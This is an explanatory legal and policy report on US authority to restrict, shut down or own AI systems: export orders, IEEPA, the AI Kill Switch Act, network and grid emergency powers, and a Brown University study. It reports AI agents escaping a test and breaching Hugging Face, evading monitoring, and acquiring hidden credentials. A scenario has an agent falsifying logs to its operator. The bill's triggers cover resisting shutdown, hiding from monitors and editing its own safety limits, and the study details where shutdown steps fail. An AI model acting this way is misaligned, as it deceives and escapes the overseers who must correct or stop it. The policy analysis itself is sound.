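Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 in the federal court in Washington. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had made the model integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). It asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would also seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026).

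Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under both the 2018 Act and the separate emergency law behind US sanctions, which protects the exchange of "informational materials". The 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to argue that an agency acted without good reasons. A challenger therefore has a better chance arguing that Commerce had no power to issue the order than that it misjudged the jailbreak.

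*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, notes that Legion dropped the case after access returned, so the court never ruled. Commerce kept its reading of the law without having to defend it, and another customer would face the same timing problem if a future order also ended within weeks. The developer is better placed to sue because it receives the letter and risks the penalties, but Anthropic had more to gain from a quick settlement than from a ruling.

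### OpenAI's limited release, and use of the tool since

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners. It said it had previewed the model's capabilities to the government and was limiting the launch at the government's request. Semafor described the partners as government-approved, while OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. The company called the limited launch a "short-term step" toward wider release in the following weeks, while officials worked out a repeatable process under the June 2 executive order.

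Commerce got this result without a letter. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best models overnight, so the request put more pressure on it than it would have a month earlier, although OpenAI may also have shared the government's concern about cyberattacks. A request also leaves customers with little to challenge in court, because it includes no license requirement, statutory citation or threat of a penalty.

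No later is-informed letter about an AI model appears to have become public. Commerce does not publish these letters, so a developer could have received one about an unreleased model and complied without anyone noticing. A second shutdown of a widely used product would be much harder to hide. As of July 23, the United States still had no trusted, standard process for judging the security risks of such models or choosing a proportionate remedy, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

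Commerce can use the tool again. The Tunisian technology site Noqta reports that Lutnick's June 30 letter reserved the right to reinstate the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Even without that reservation, Lutnick could send another letter.

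## The US International Emergency Economic Powers Act and foreign users of American AI

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the law behind most US sanctions, covers dealings in any property in which a foreigner has an interest, including a foreign lab's contract with an American cloud company. Unlike the export statute that Commerce used in June 2026, it does not require a controlled item or an export. IEEPA gives the president very little power over a company whose owners, suppliers and customers are all American.

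### From a declared threat to a closed account

IEEPA grew out of a First World War law, the Trading with the Enemy Act. In the 1930s Congress extended that law to peacetime emergencies and to domestic as well as international transactions. Presidents later used it to seize foreigners' assets, restrict exports and deter gold hoarding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2019). In 1977 Congress passed IEEPA, which gave presidents narrower peacetime powers that excluded purely domestic transactions.

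To use IEEPA, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad. The president can use the powers only against that threat, and a new threat requires a new declaration. The president must report the reasons to Congress immediately and send updates every six months.

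The emergency declaration gives the president the powers in 50 U.S.C. § 1702, part of the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter. He can "regulate, direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit" dealings in property, including its use, transfer and export, if "any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest" in it. He can also investigate such dealings and freeze the property during the investigation.

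The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control usually applies IEEPA by putting a foreign person or company on a sanctions list. Americans must then freeze any property they hold for that person or company and stop doing business with them unless Treasury grants a license. If Treasury listed a foreign AI lab, American cloud companies would have to stop renting machines to it, and model developers would have to close its accounts. The lab could not successfully sue them for breach of contract, because IEEPA protects companies that comply.

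The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. Treasury can impose it even on a company that did not know it was dealing with a listed customer. A willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison, the same maximums as under the 2018 export statute.

A company can challenge the government in court somewhat more easily under IEEPA than under that statute, because IEEPA does not exempt agencies from the usual claim that they acted without good reasons. Judges still tend to defer to the government on sanctions, and the government can show them classified evidence that the company never sees.

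### Domestic firms and the power to confiscate

A foreign threat is enough for the president to declare an emergency, but an order against a particular American company is allowed only if a foreigner also has an interest in the property it concerns.

Courts read "any interest" broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let Treasury continue to freeze the assets of a charity incorporated in Illinois, reasoning that IEEPA covers beneficial interests as well as legal title. An American AI company that held money or models on behalf of a foreign group could face a similar freeze. Having a few foreign shareholders would probably not expose a company to one, because shareholders do not own a company's property. Treasury normally treats a company as blocked only when blocked persons own at least half of it.

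Blocking freezes property but leaves title with the owner, so blocking a data center does not let the government use it as its own. IEEPA's words "direct and compel" allow more than a freeze. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld orders that made American banks hand over frozen Iranian assets, part of the deal that freed the US hostages in Tehran. A president might use this power to make a cloud company transfer files it stores for a foreign lab. It would not have helped Hegseth make Anthropic supply Claude, because no foreigner had an interest in a contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

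Congress added IEEPA's only power to take title to property in the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001, after the September 11 attacks. The president can use it only while the country is fighting an armed conflict or after a foreign state or its citizens have attacked it. He can then confiscate the property of any foreign person, organization or country that he finds to have planned, approved, assisted or taken part in the fighting or the attack. Title passes to an agency or person he chooses, who can use or sell the property for the benefit of the United States. President George W. Bush used this power in March 2003 to take Iraqi state property at the start of the Iraq war.

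The clause does not cover a foreign government that the United States merely opposes. The United States was not itself fighting Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and Congress passed a separate law in 2024 to allow the confiscation of Russian state assets. The fighting with Iran in 2026 probably did meet the condition, though the United States can probably reach few if any Iranian AI assets. In a war with a richer adversary, the president could take a data center in Texas that belonged to a company aiding the enemy. He could also take that company's shares in an American AI developer, but could not use the clause to take the rest of the developer.

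### Informational materials and model weights

IEEPA bars the president from regulating, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "any information or informational materials". The exemption covers commercial and non-commercial exchanges, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The statute's examples include publications, films, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds.

Federal courts relied on this exemption to block the first Trump administration from banning TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, under IEEPA. In 2024 Congress passed a narrower law against apps controlled by foreign adversaries, and the Supreme Court upheld it (Del Terzo, 2026, *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*). A president who relied on IEEPA alone to ban a foreign chatbot could face the same objection.

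Published model weights have a fairly good claim to IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. A developer that posts weights online makes a finished file available to everyone, much as a publisher does, and the exemption applies regardless of format. The government could argue that weights are a tool people run, whereas the statute's examples are mostly things people read, watch or listen to. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

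Treasury's sanctions rules may decide many cases, because they limit IEEPA's exemption for informational materials to those "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. Weights already on the internet meet that test, but answers that a hosted model generates for a foreign customer do not, because they don't exist until the customer asks for them. Adapting a model for a foreign client would also fall outside the exemption. An order against Americans downloading DeepSeek's open weights would therefore be harder to defend than an order against paying DeepSeek to customize a model.

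The exemption excludes exports that the government controls for national security under the export laws. The Biden administration's control category for weights might have supported an argument that unpublished models fall outside the exemption, but it did not cover openly published ones. Commerce removed that category on November 19, 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

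The First Amendment may also protect some exchanges with sanctioned foreigners. An ASU Law article describes a July 2025 injunction in a case where American advocates said sanctions on the International Criminal Court stopped them from giving it legal analysis and evidence. An American researcher who published weights or safety advice that a sanctioned lab could use might raise a similar claim.

### The supply chain, cloud and investment rules

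The government has built three programs on IEEPA that affect AI, each under its own declared emergency. The first covers foreign technology coming into the United States. President Trump's Executive Order 13873 of May 2019 let Commerce prohibit transactions that pose an undue risk and involve information and communications technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or directs. Commerce finalized its implementing rules in December 2024, and they are in force.

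Commerce first used the supply chain rules to ban a product in June 2024, when it prohibited antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. In January 2025 it issued a ban on certain Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars, with the software restrictions starting in model year 2027. The rules also cover AI, so Commerce could use them to keep a Chinese model out of American products, but they give it no control over foreigners who use American models.

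The second program would have covered those users much more directly. In January 2024, Commerce proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify their foreign customers' identities. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, a law firm's summary, notes that these companies' foreign resellers would have had to do the same. The proposal relied on an emergency over malicious cyber activity, according to Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024).

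Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers whose transactions could result in a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a company would have had "knowledge" of such a transaction if it was aware of a high probability of one, including when it had deliberately avoided finding out. The reports would have shown the government who was renting the machines, which export licenses for chips do not do when the chips stay in an American data center.

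AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. President Trump had already revoked one of the two orders behind the rule, Biden's 2023 order on AI. The other, from the last days of Trump's first term, supports the rule's identity checks but does not specifically address training large models.

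The third program, created by a 2023 order, restricts American investment abroad. Treasury prohibits some American investments in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI, and requires notice of others. Its rules took effect in January 2025 and prohibit, for example, covered investments in a company developing a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. In December 2025 Congress put outbound investment controls into a separate statute and gave Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new rules. The program will then depend much less on an emergency declaration.

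Commerce has found a way to limit foreign access to computing without IEEPA. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy paper from IAPS, estimates that the computing China reportedly rents could raise its total supply by at least 60% in 2026. The bill, which would let Commerce control remote access itself, was still "moving through Congress" on July 30, according to the law firm Freshfields.

The rule that took effect on November 19 controls the chips instead. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center that will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power, or about 760 Nvidia H100s. Data centers already above it have 90 days to get a license. BIS (2026) describes the target as remote computing through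 data centers in third countries, so a Chinese lab that rents chips inside the United States seems to be outside the rule, though IEEPA would still reach it.

### The Supreme Court's tariff ruling

In 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs, declaring emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He set duties of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners and at one point raised the total on most Chinese goods to 145%. On February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

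The government based its claim to tariff powers on the words "regulate" and "importation" in § 1702, which are 16 words apart. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that a power to regulate does not ordinarily include a power to tax, and that Congress explicitly mentions duties and limits them when it delegates tariff powers. The government's reading would also have made the clause partly unconstitutional, because the clause covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing. In nearly 50 years, no president had used IEEPA for tariffs.

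The ruling does little to weaken ordinary sanctions. Roberts described the verbs in § 1702 as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". Cleary Trade Watch's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) concludes that the president's sanctions power is mostly untouched. Treasury can therefore still order American companies to stop serving a foreign AI lab. It probably cannot charge that lab a fee for access, since the decision apparently rules out any other financial exaction under IEEPA, according to an essay in Lawfare.

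This leaves the president with more power to prohibit a transaction than to tax it. The government had argued that IEEPA must allow tariffs because they are milder than bans, but the Court replied that taxing is a different kind of power. Justice Neil Gorsuch acknowledged in a concurrence that IEEPA permits more severe restrictions than tariffs. For AI, officials could therefore impose a complete cutoff where they might have preferred a charge.

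The legality of a ban on all foreign use of American models would be harder to predict, because the ban would be as novel and costly as the tariffs. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* suggests that companies challenging sanctions and export limits can cite the refusal to exempt foreign affairs from the major questions doctrine. That may overstate how much the ruling helps them, because only the three justices who relied on the doctrine refused the exemption, and they tied their refusal to the Constitution giving the tariff power to Congress alone.

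Del Terzo, following Gorsuch's approach, asks what power the president would have without the statute. For tariffs, the president had none. For military technology, he could at least cite his role as commander in chief, which would be a better argument for keeping a hacking model from a hostile army than for stopping a foreign accountant from using a chatbot. But IEEPA's wording also matters, and "prohibit" describes a ban far more plainly than "regulate" describes a tax. A ban on foreign use that rested on a real foreign threat would have a good chance in court, apart from problems with free speech and informational materials.

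### One order and two labs

Suppose the president declares an emergency over foreign AI systems built for cyberattacks, then bars anyone from supplying computing power to train a model with more than 10^26 operations without a license from the Commerce Department.

Suppose a lab in Shanghai rents 20,000 GPUs in a Virginia data center to train a model. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, it pays the cloud company $36 million for 30 days. The lab is a foreign national with an interest in the rental contract, and the cloud company is subject to US jurisdiction, so an order blocking the rental would fit § 1702. If the company ignored the order for the 30 days, the civil penalty could reach $72 million, twice the value of the transaction. The informational-materials exemption would not help the lab much, because it is buying computing time. The president could also freeze the partly trained weights stored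 in Virginia, although the lab might argue that those are information.

Suppose an American lab rents the same number of GPUs in the same building to train a model for hospitals in Ohio. Americans own the lab, and it has no foreign lenders or customers. Its model might be just as dangerous, and the emergency declaration is just as valid, but no foreigner has an interest in the rental contract or the weights. A court should hold that IEEPA does not authorize the order against this lab. The government might argue that the chips came from Taiwan, but a manufacturer normally keeps no interest in a chip it has sold.

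If the American lab then signed a contract with a hospital in Toronto, the president could prohibit that sale because the customer is foreign. He would not gain control over the lab's work for Ohio, and the training run could continue.

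## US powers to shut down models, networks and data centers

No federal statute clearly lets officials order an American company to switch off a model because the model has become dangerous. IEEPA requires a foreign interest, and the June 2026 export order led to two models going offline only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. Some members of Congress and California's governor have proposed creating such a power. For now, officials would have to rely on older laws on communications networks and electricity, which Congress wrote for wars and blackouts.

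### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is a bipartisan bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, brought to the House on July 23, 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had escaped an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill, would cover any system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would apply to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through an online service or programming interface, and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

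At $2.50 per GPU-hour, $100 million buys 40 million GPU-hours, or 20,000 GPUs running for about 83 days. The 30-day training run in the IEEPA example cost $36 million, so it would fall well below the threshold. The revenue test would also exclude a new developer in its first year of sales, however capable its model. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would have to update both definitions by rule every year. DHS would consider what the systems can do and how companies make their weights available, so officials could widen the law considerably without new legislation.

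Within 90 days of enactment, DHS would have to require each covered company to maintain the ability to stop its model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model or moving customers to an earlier version, and take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. A sudden shutdown could harm a hospital or utility that relied on the model. DHS's voluntary standards on how to shut a system down would be due 180 days after enactment, three months after the mandatory rules.

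DHS could order a company to use these abilities after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
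- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Control is lost, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorized access to its weights.

Only the second kind requires harm. The fourth is very broad, since a coding agent that disables a test to finish a job is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The main safeguard is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which would give a company a good argument against a full shutdown over a small lapse.

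*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a power over any system "that can cause catastrophic harm". The trigger in the bill's text is narrower. It requires an incident to have happened already, so officials who discovered a dangerous ability before anything went wrong could not use the power.

The bill also excludes incidents that occur during red-teaming or other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) discusses this exception alongside the Hugging Face breach, which began during a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. DHS could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that an agent attacking another company has left that environment. The bill's limit to systems that a company offers to others is harder to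 avoid. DHS might still have had authority over the Hugging Face breach, because Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agent combined the unreleased model with OpenAI's GPT. DHS would have no authority if a company used a model only internally.

If DHS orders a shutdown under the bill, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied, which DHS then checks by audit or inspection. The company has 48 hours from the order to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If DHS doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as denied. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

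The bill sets no expiry date for an order and gives customers no right to petition. It also does not specify how closely judges should examine DHS's determination. The D.C. Circuit deferred heavily to the Pentagon in the Anthropic case, and it might defer to DHS in the same way if an order followed consultation with the intelligence director.

A company that broke the Act's ordinary requirements could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it defied an emergency order. DHS would have to give the company notice and a chance for a hearing before imposing either penalty. The $20 million maximum is almost 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but about 15% of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion. For the largest developers, the more serious threat is that the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the order.

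Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates objects that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and that he prefers mandatory monitoring. Monitoring and a shutdown power are compatible, since DHS could not detect most covered incidents without monitoring. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, raises a different concern, that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. After the Anthropic dispute, officials could plausibly use a minor incident as a pretext. But the June export order showed that they can already take a model offline without publishing their reasons or pointing to an incident. The bill would at least require a finding and a report to Congress, although officials could still use export law instead.

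In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise a member would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses but President Trump could veto it. Trump has expressed vague support for the idea. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes him saying there will always be "something to stop them".

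### The California proposal

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in shutdown capabilities, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2026 he ordered a panel of experts to consider a shutoff mechanism, and on November 18 he released recommendations that go further than the bill he vetoed. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

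| | AI Kill Switch Act | California recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred outside testing | A system poses an imminent danger and its developer cannot or will not contain it |
| Decision-maker | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | The state of California |
| Court review | The D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days; asking DHS to reconsider does not suspend the order | Ordinary review in state court, unless the legislature provides otherwise |

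The California trigger, set out in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena, 2026), would let officials act before any harm occurred, but only as a last resort, because a developer that was already containing the problem would have a defense. Under the federal bill, DHS would have to wait for an incident but could then issue an order even if the company had the problem under control.

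Under ordinary California procedure, a company could ask a superior court judge to set aside a state agency's order and to suspend it while the case is pending. That protects companies better than the federal bill does, but the judge would have to decide very quickly whether a technical danger was real. The legislature would also have difficulty choosing which official gives the order, because that official would need technical staff on call and some distance from the governor's political disputes.

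A California shutdown order could affect people far outside the state. A developer in San Francisco could comply by switching off servers in Virginia, which would also cut off its customers in Ohio. The developer could argue that California was regulating commerce in other states, which the Constitution limits. California would answer that it was directing a company within its borders to control its own product.

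Congress could also override the state. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it, would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Shutdown orders are not on that list, but the state would have trouble using them well without the reports and audits. Trahan's office said in a November 19 summary that more protective state laws would survive.

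Newsom said on November 23 that he wanted legislation within 30 days, before he leaves office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). On December 7, lawmakers introduced a package that included emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

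Other proposals in Congress put more of the responsibility on companies. The AI Emergency Button Act, by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would have required developers to include a way for humans to shut down their systems, but the Senate blocked it in September. The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct a federal standards agency to write guidelines for identifying AI agents and revoking their access.

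### Closing or taking over communications networks

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) is the closest thing in existing law to a power to shut off the internet. It sets different rules for radio and wire communications.

The president may close radio stations or let a government department use or control them, with just compensation to the owners. He must first proclaim a war, a threat of war, a "state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency", or a need to preserve US neutrality. To do the same with wires, which include cables, he must proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States". Congress added the wire power in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor. That power lasts until six months after the war or threat ends, unless Congress ends it sooner.

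An emergency caused by a runaway AI system would therefore probably let the president close cell towers and satellite links, but not the fiber that carries most traffic to and from data centers. To close the fiber, he would have to link the emergency to a war or a threat of one. That would be easy if a foreign military had released the system, and much harder if a California company had lost control of its product. He could also point to an unrelated conflict, such as the fighting with Iran in 2026. The statute does not expressly require the closure to be related to the war he proclaims, although he must find it necessary for national security and defense.

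Whether the wire power reaches the internet depends on the Act's definition of wire communication, which covers the transmission of "writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" by wire or cable, along with the facilities and services incidental to it. Internet traffic over fiber fits this definition well. In a 2019 *Atlantic* article, Elizabeth Goitein warned that a president could try to use section 706 to control internet traffic.

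The argument against that reading is that Congress wrote the provision for telephone and telegraph companies, and that closing the internet would affect speech and commerce on a scale Congress did not consider in 1942. A court might require clearer authorization to close the internet, and the First Amendment would be a serious obstacle. Closing only one building's connections would be easier to defend.

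Legislators have disagreed about section 706 without settling its meaning. In 2010 critics called a cybersecurity bill by Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins an internet kill switch. Its supporters replied that section 706 already gave the president broader and cruder powers than the bill would. In 2020 members of both parties proposed the Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act to narrow section 706, but Congress did not pass it.

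Data centers raise a separate problem because they process information as well as transmit it. The government could argue that servers answering users' requests are facilities incidental to transmission. The best precedent against this argument is *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), in which the D.C. Circuit rejected a rule on the design of television receivers. The court held that the Communications Act's definitions did not cover what equipment does once a transmission has ended. By that reasoning, section 706 might let the president cut a data center's outside connections, but not stop a training run inside it.

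Cutting a data center's network connections could contain a dangerous system if officials found every line. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) already has a procedure for shutting down cellular service in a crisis, Standard Operating Procedure 303. It relies on asking network operators to carry out the shutdown. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit let the department keep most of the procedure secret.

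### Emergency orders over electricity

Cutting off a data center's electricity would stop its chips, but the main federal emergency power over electricity is meant to maintain supply. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order temporary connections, and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity, without notice or a hearing. The secretary can use this power during a war, or in an emergency caused by a surge in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, "or other causes".

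The Department of Energy uses this power regularly. Its *Energy Secretary Secures Grid Across 17 States Amid Period of Hot Weather* (2026) announces a July emergency order to reduce the risk of blackouts. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites, which relieved the grid while the computers kept running.

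The emergencies listed in section 202(c) all concern the supply of electricity, so "other causes" most naturally means other causes of a shortage. A government lawyer who wanted to use the section against a data center would argue that a power to direct where electricity goes includes a power to direct it away from the data center. But the Act generally leaves retail electricity sales to the states, and a data center usually buys its power from a local utility. State rules typically require utilities to serve paying customers and list the grounds for disconnecting them, such as unpaid bills or unsafe wiring.

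Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015 to deal with threats such as cyberattacks on the grid, fits better when an AI system is attacking power stations. Once the president identifies a grid security emergency in writing, the Energy Secretary can order emergency measures for up to 15 days at a time, including against companies that use critical electric infrastructure. The secretary could plausibly order a utility to disconnect the data center running the AI system. The order would have to protect the grid's reliability, so it could not be used against a system that was only stealing from banks.

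Texas may soon have some of the equipment needed to cut power to data centers in an emergency. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, requires new large electricity users to install equipment that lets the grid operator cut their supply when the grid is so short of power that it must disconnect customers. The operator could physically use this equipment on a data center running a dangerous model, but the law authorizes its use for power shortages.

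### The Brown University study

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and lawfully cut off electricity to stop an escaped AI system. The paper studied data centers that run finished models. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, and these sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than training sites.

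The study treats cutting power as the last of six steps, because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the problem | Developer or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnecting it voluntarily and revoking its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It holds accounts that nobody knows about |
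| Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
| Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or is compromised |
| Forcing a network disconnection | Network companies and the operator | Officials must block every path, with untested or unsuitable legal powers |
| Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system moves to computers abroad |

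Colgan and colleagues note that AI agents in tests have already shown signs that they can evade monitoring, and have acquired credentials unknown to their operators. The researchers expect officials to need the last step if the developer refuses to act or has lost control, if the system has compromised the developer's own tools, or if people cannot agree in time that control is gone. A capable system could cause all of these failures at once by deceiving staff and falsifying what they see, so the failures are more likely to happen together than if each happened by chance.

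Their scenario is deliberately modest, because in a catastrophe officials might ignore the legal obstacles. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented space in a data center. The developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and creates new credentials for itself under the firm's billing account. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

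The existing and proposed powers fit this case poorly. A mid-sized firm would probably not earn enough to fall under the AI Kill Switch Act, and an order to the developer would not stop a copy the developer cannot reach. Closing the data center's fiber under Section 706 would require a war or a threat of war. Section 215A might apply because the agent has entered utilities, but only if officials could show a threat to the grid. An order to cut power without a statute behind it would face the same objection as Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

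The study identifies five ways a power cutoff could fail, including difficulty finding the machines, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Finding the machines is hard partly because the people who detect an intrusion usually see the accounts and addresses the agent uses, which may be far from the servers that run it. The cutoff fails altogether if the agent can restart elsewhere faster than officials can issue an order, and the study acknowledges that some agents seem able to move to almost any device.

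Data centers are built to keep running when they lose grid power. Batteries carry the load for the first moments, and then generators start. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia led about 60 data centers with some 1,500 megawatts of demand to switch to their own backup systems, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability. Operators commonly store enough fuel for a day or more, and some AI data centers generate their own power all the time. Cutting the power to shut down a data center would therefore also require someone to turn off the generators on site, and anyone with the access to do that could probably turn off the servers directly.

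Colgan and colleagues argue that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. This is somewhat unfair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to build ways to stop models they host. But the criticism is sound for models running on someone else's machines, which the developer and DHS may both be unable to stop.

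The study identifies the courts as the realistic route to a shutdown if companies do not act voluntarily. The Justice Department's action against Coreflood, a network of infected computers that criminals used to steal financial information, is a useful precedent. In April 2011 a federal court in Connecticut let the government replace the network's control servers and send infected machines a command to stop the malware. Prosecutors could seek similar orders against an AI agent, or a warrant to seize the servers it runs on. But the Coreflood investigators knew which servers to take, while an AI agent could be harder to locate and might try to persuade data center staff not to cooperate.

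## US government ownership of AI companies, in full or in part

Ownership gives a government a continuing say in what a company builds, whereas a shutdown order stops a system once. Since June 2025 the US government has acquired shares, or rights to shares, in dozens of companies, including the chipmaker Intel. President Trump has talked about doing the same with AI model developers, and some writers on the left want the state to take them over completely.

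### Four kinds of claim on a company

| Form | What the state gets | Does it need an act of Congress? | What owners are owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalization | The whole company, including the power to choose its managers | Yes, a new one | Just compensation, normally market value |
| Minority stake | Part of the profits and whatever votes the deal gives it | The agency needs legal authority to spend the money and hold the shares, and existing laws are often unclear | The price the company accepts |
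| Golden share | A veto over listed decisions, usually with no share of profits | Not if the company accepts it in return for an approval the government can lawfully withhold | Nothing beyond what the company negotiates |
| Right to use inventions | Permission to use patents and copyrighted work | No, 28 U.S.C. § 1498 already grants it | "Reasonable and entire compensation", afterwards |

No current statute lets the president nationalize an AI developer in peacetime, and an order without statutory authority would probably be struck down, as Truman's steel seizure was. Congress would also have to fund the purchase. Investors valued OpenAI alone at $852 billion in March 2026, close to a year of US defense spending. Owners can claim the market value at the time of the taking, so nationalization would cost less after a crash in AI shares. Congress would have to decide what to buy as well, since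 Google's AI lab, for example, is part of a much larger company.

The government acquires a minority stake by agreement, not by force, so the legal doubt is whether the agency has authority to own shares. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that among the agencies holding shares, only the Development Finance Corporation, which invests abroad, has clear statutory authority to own equity. The Commerce Department paid for its Intel shares with money from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip production. The law lets Commerce make agreements on terms it considers appropriate but does not expressly mention shares. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, warns that any branch of government could later find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable". A lawsuit is unlikely, because taxpayers generally cannot sue over federal spending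 and Intel's shareholders have done well since the deal.

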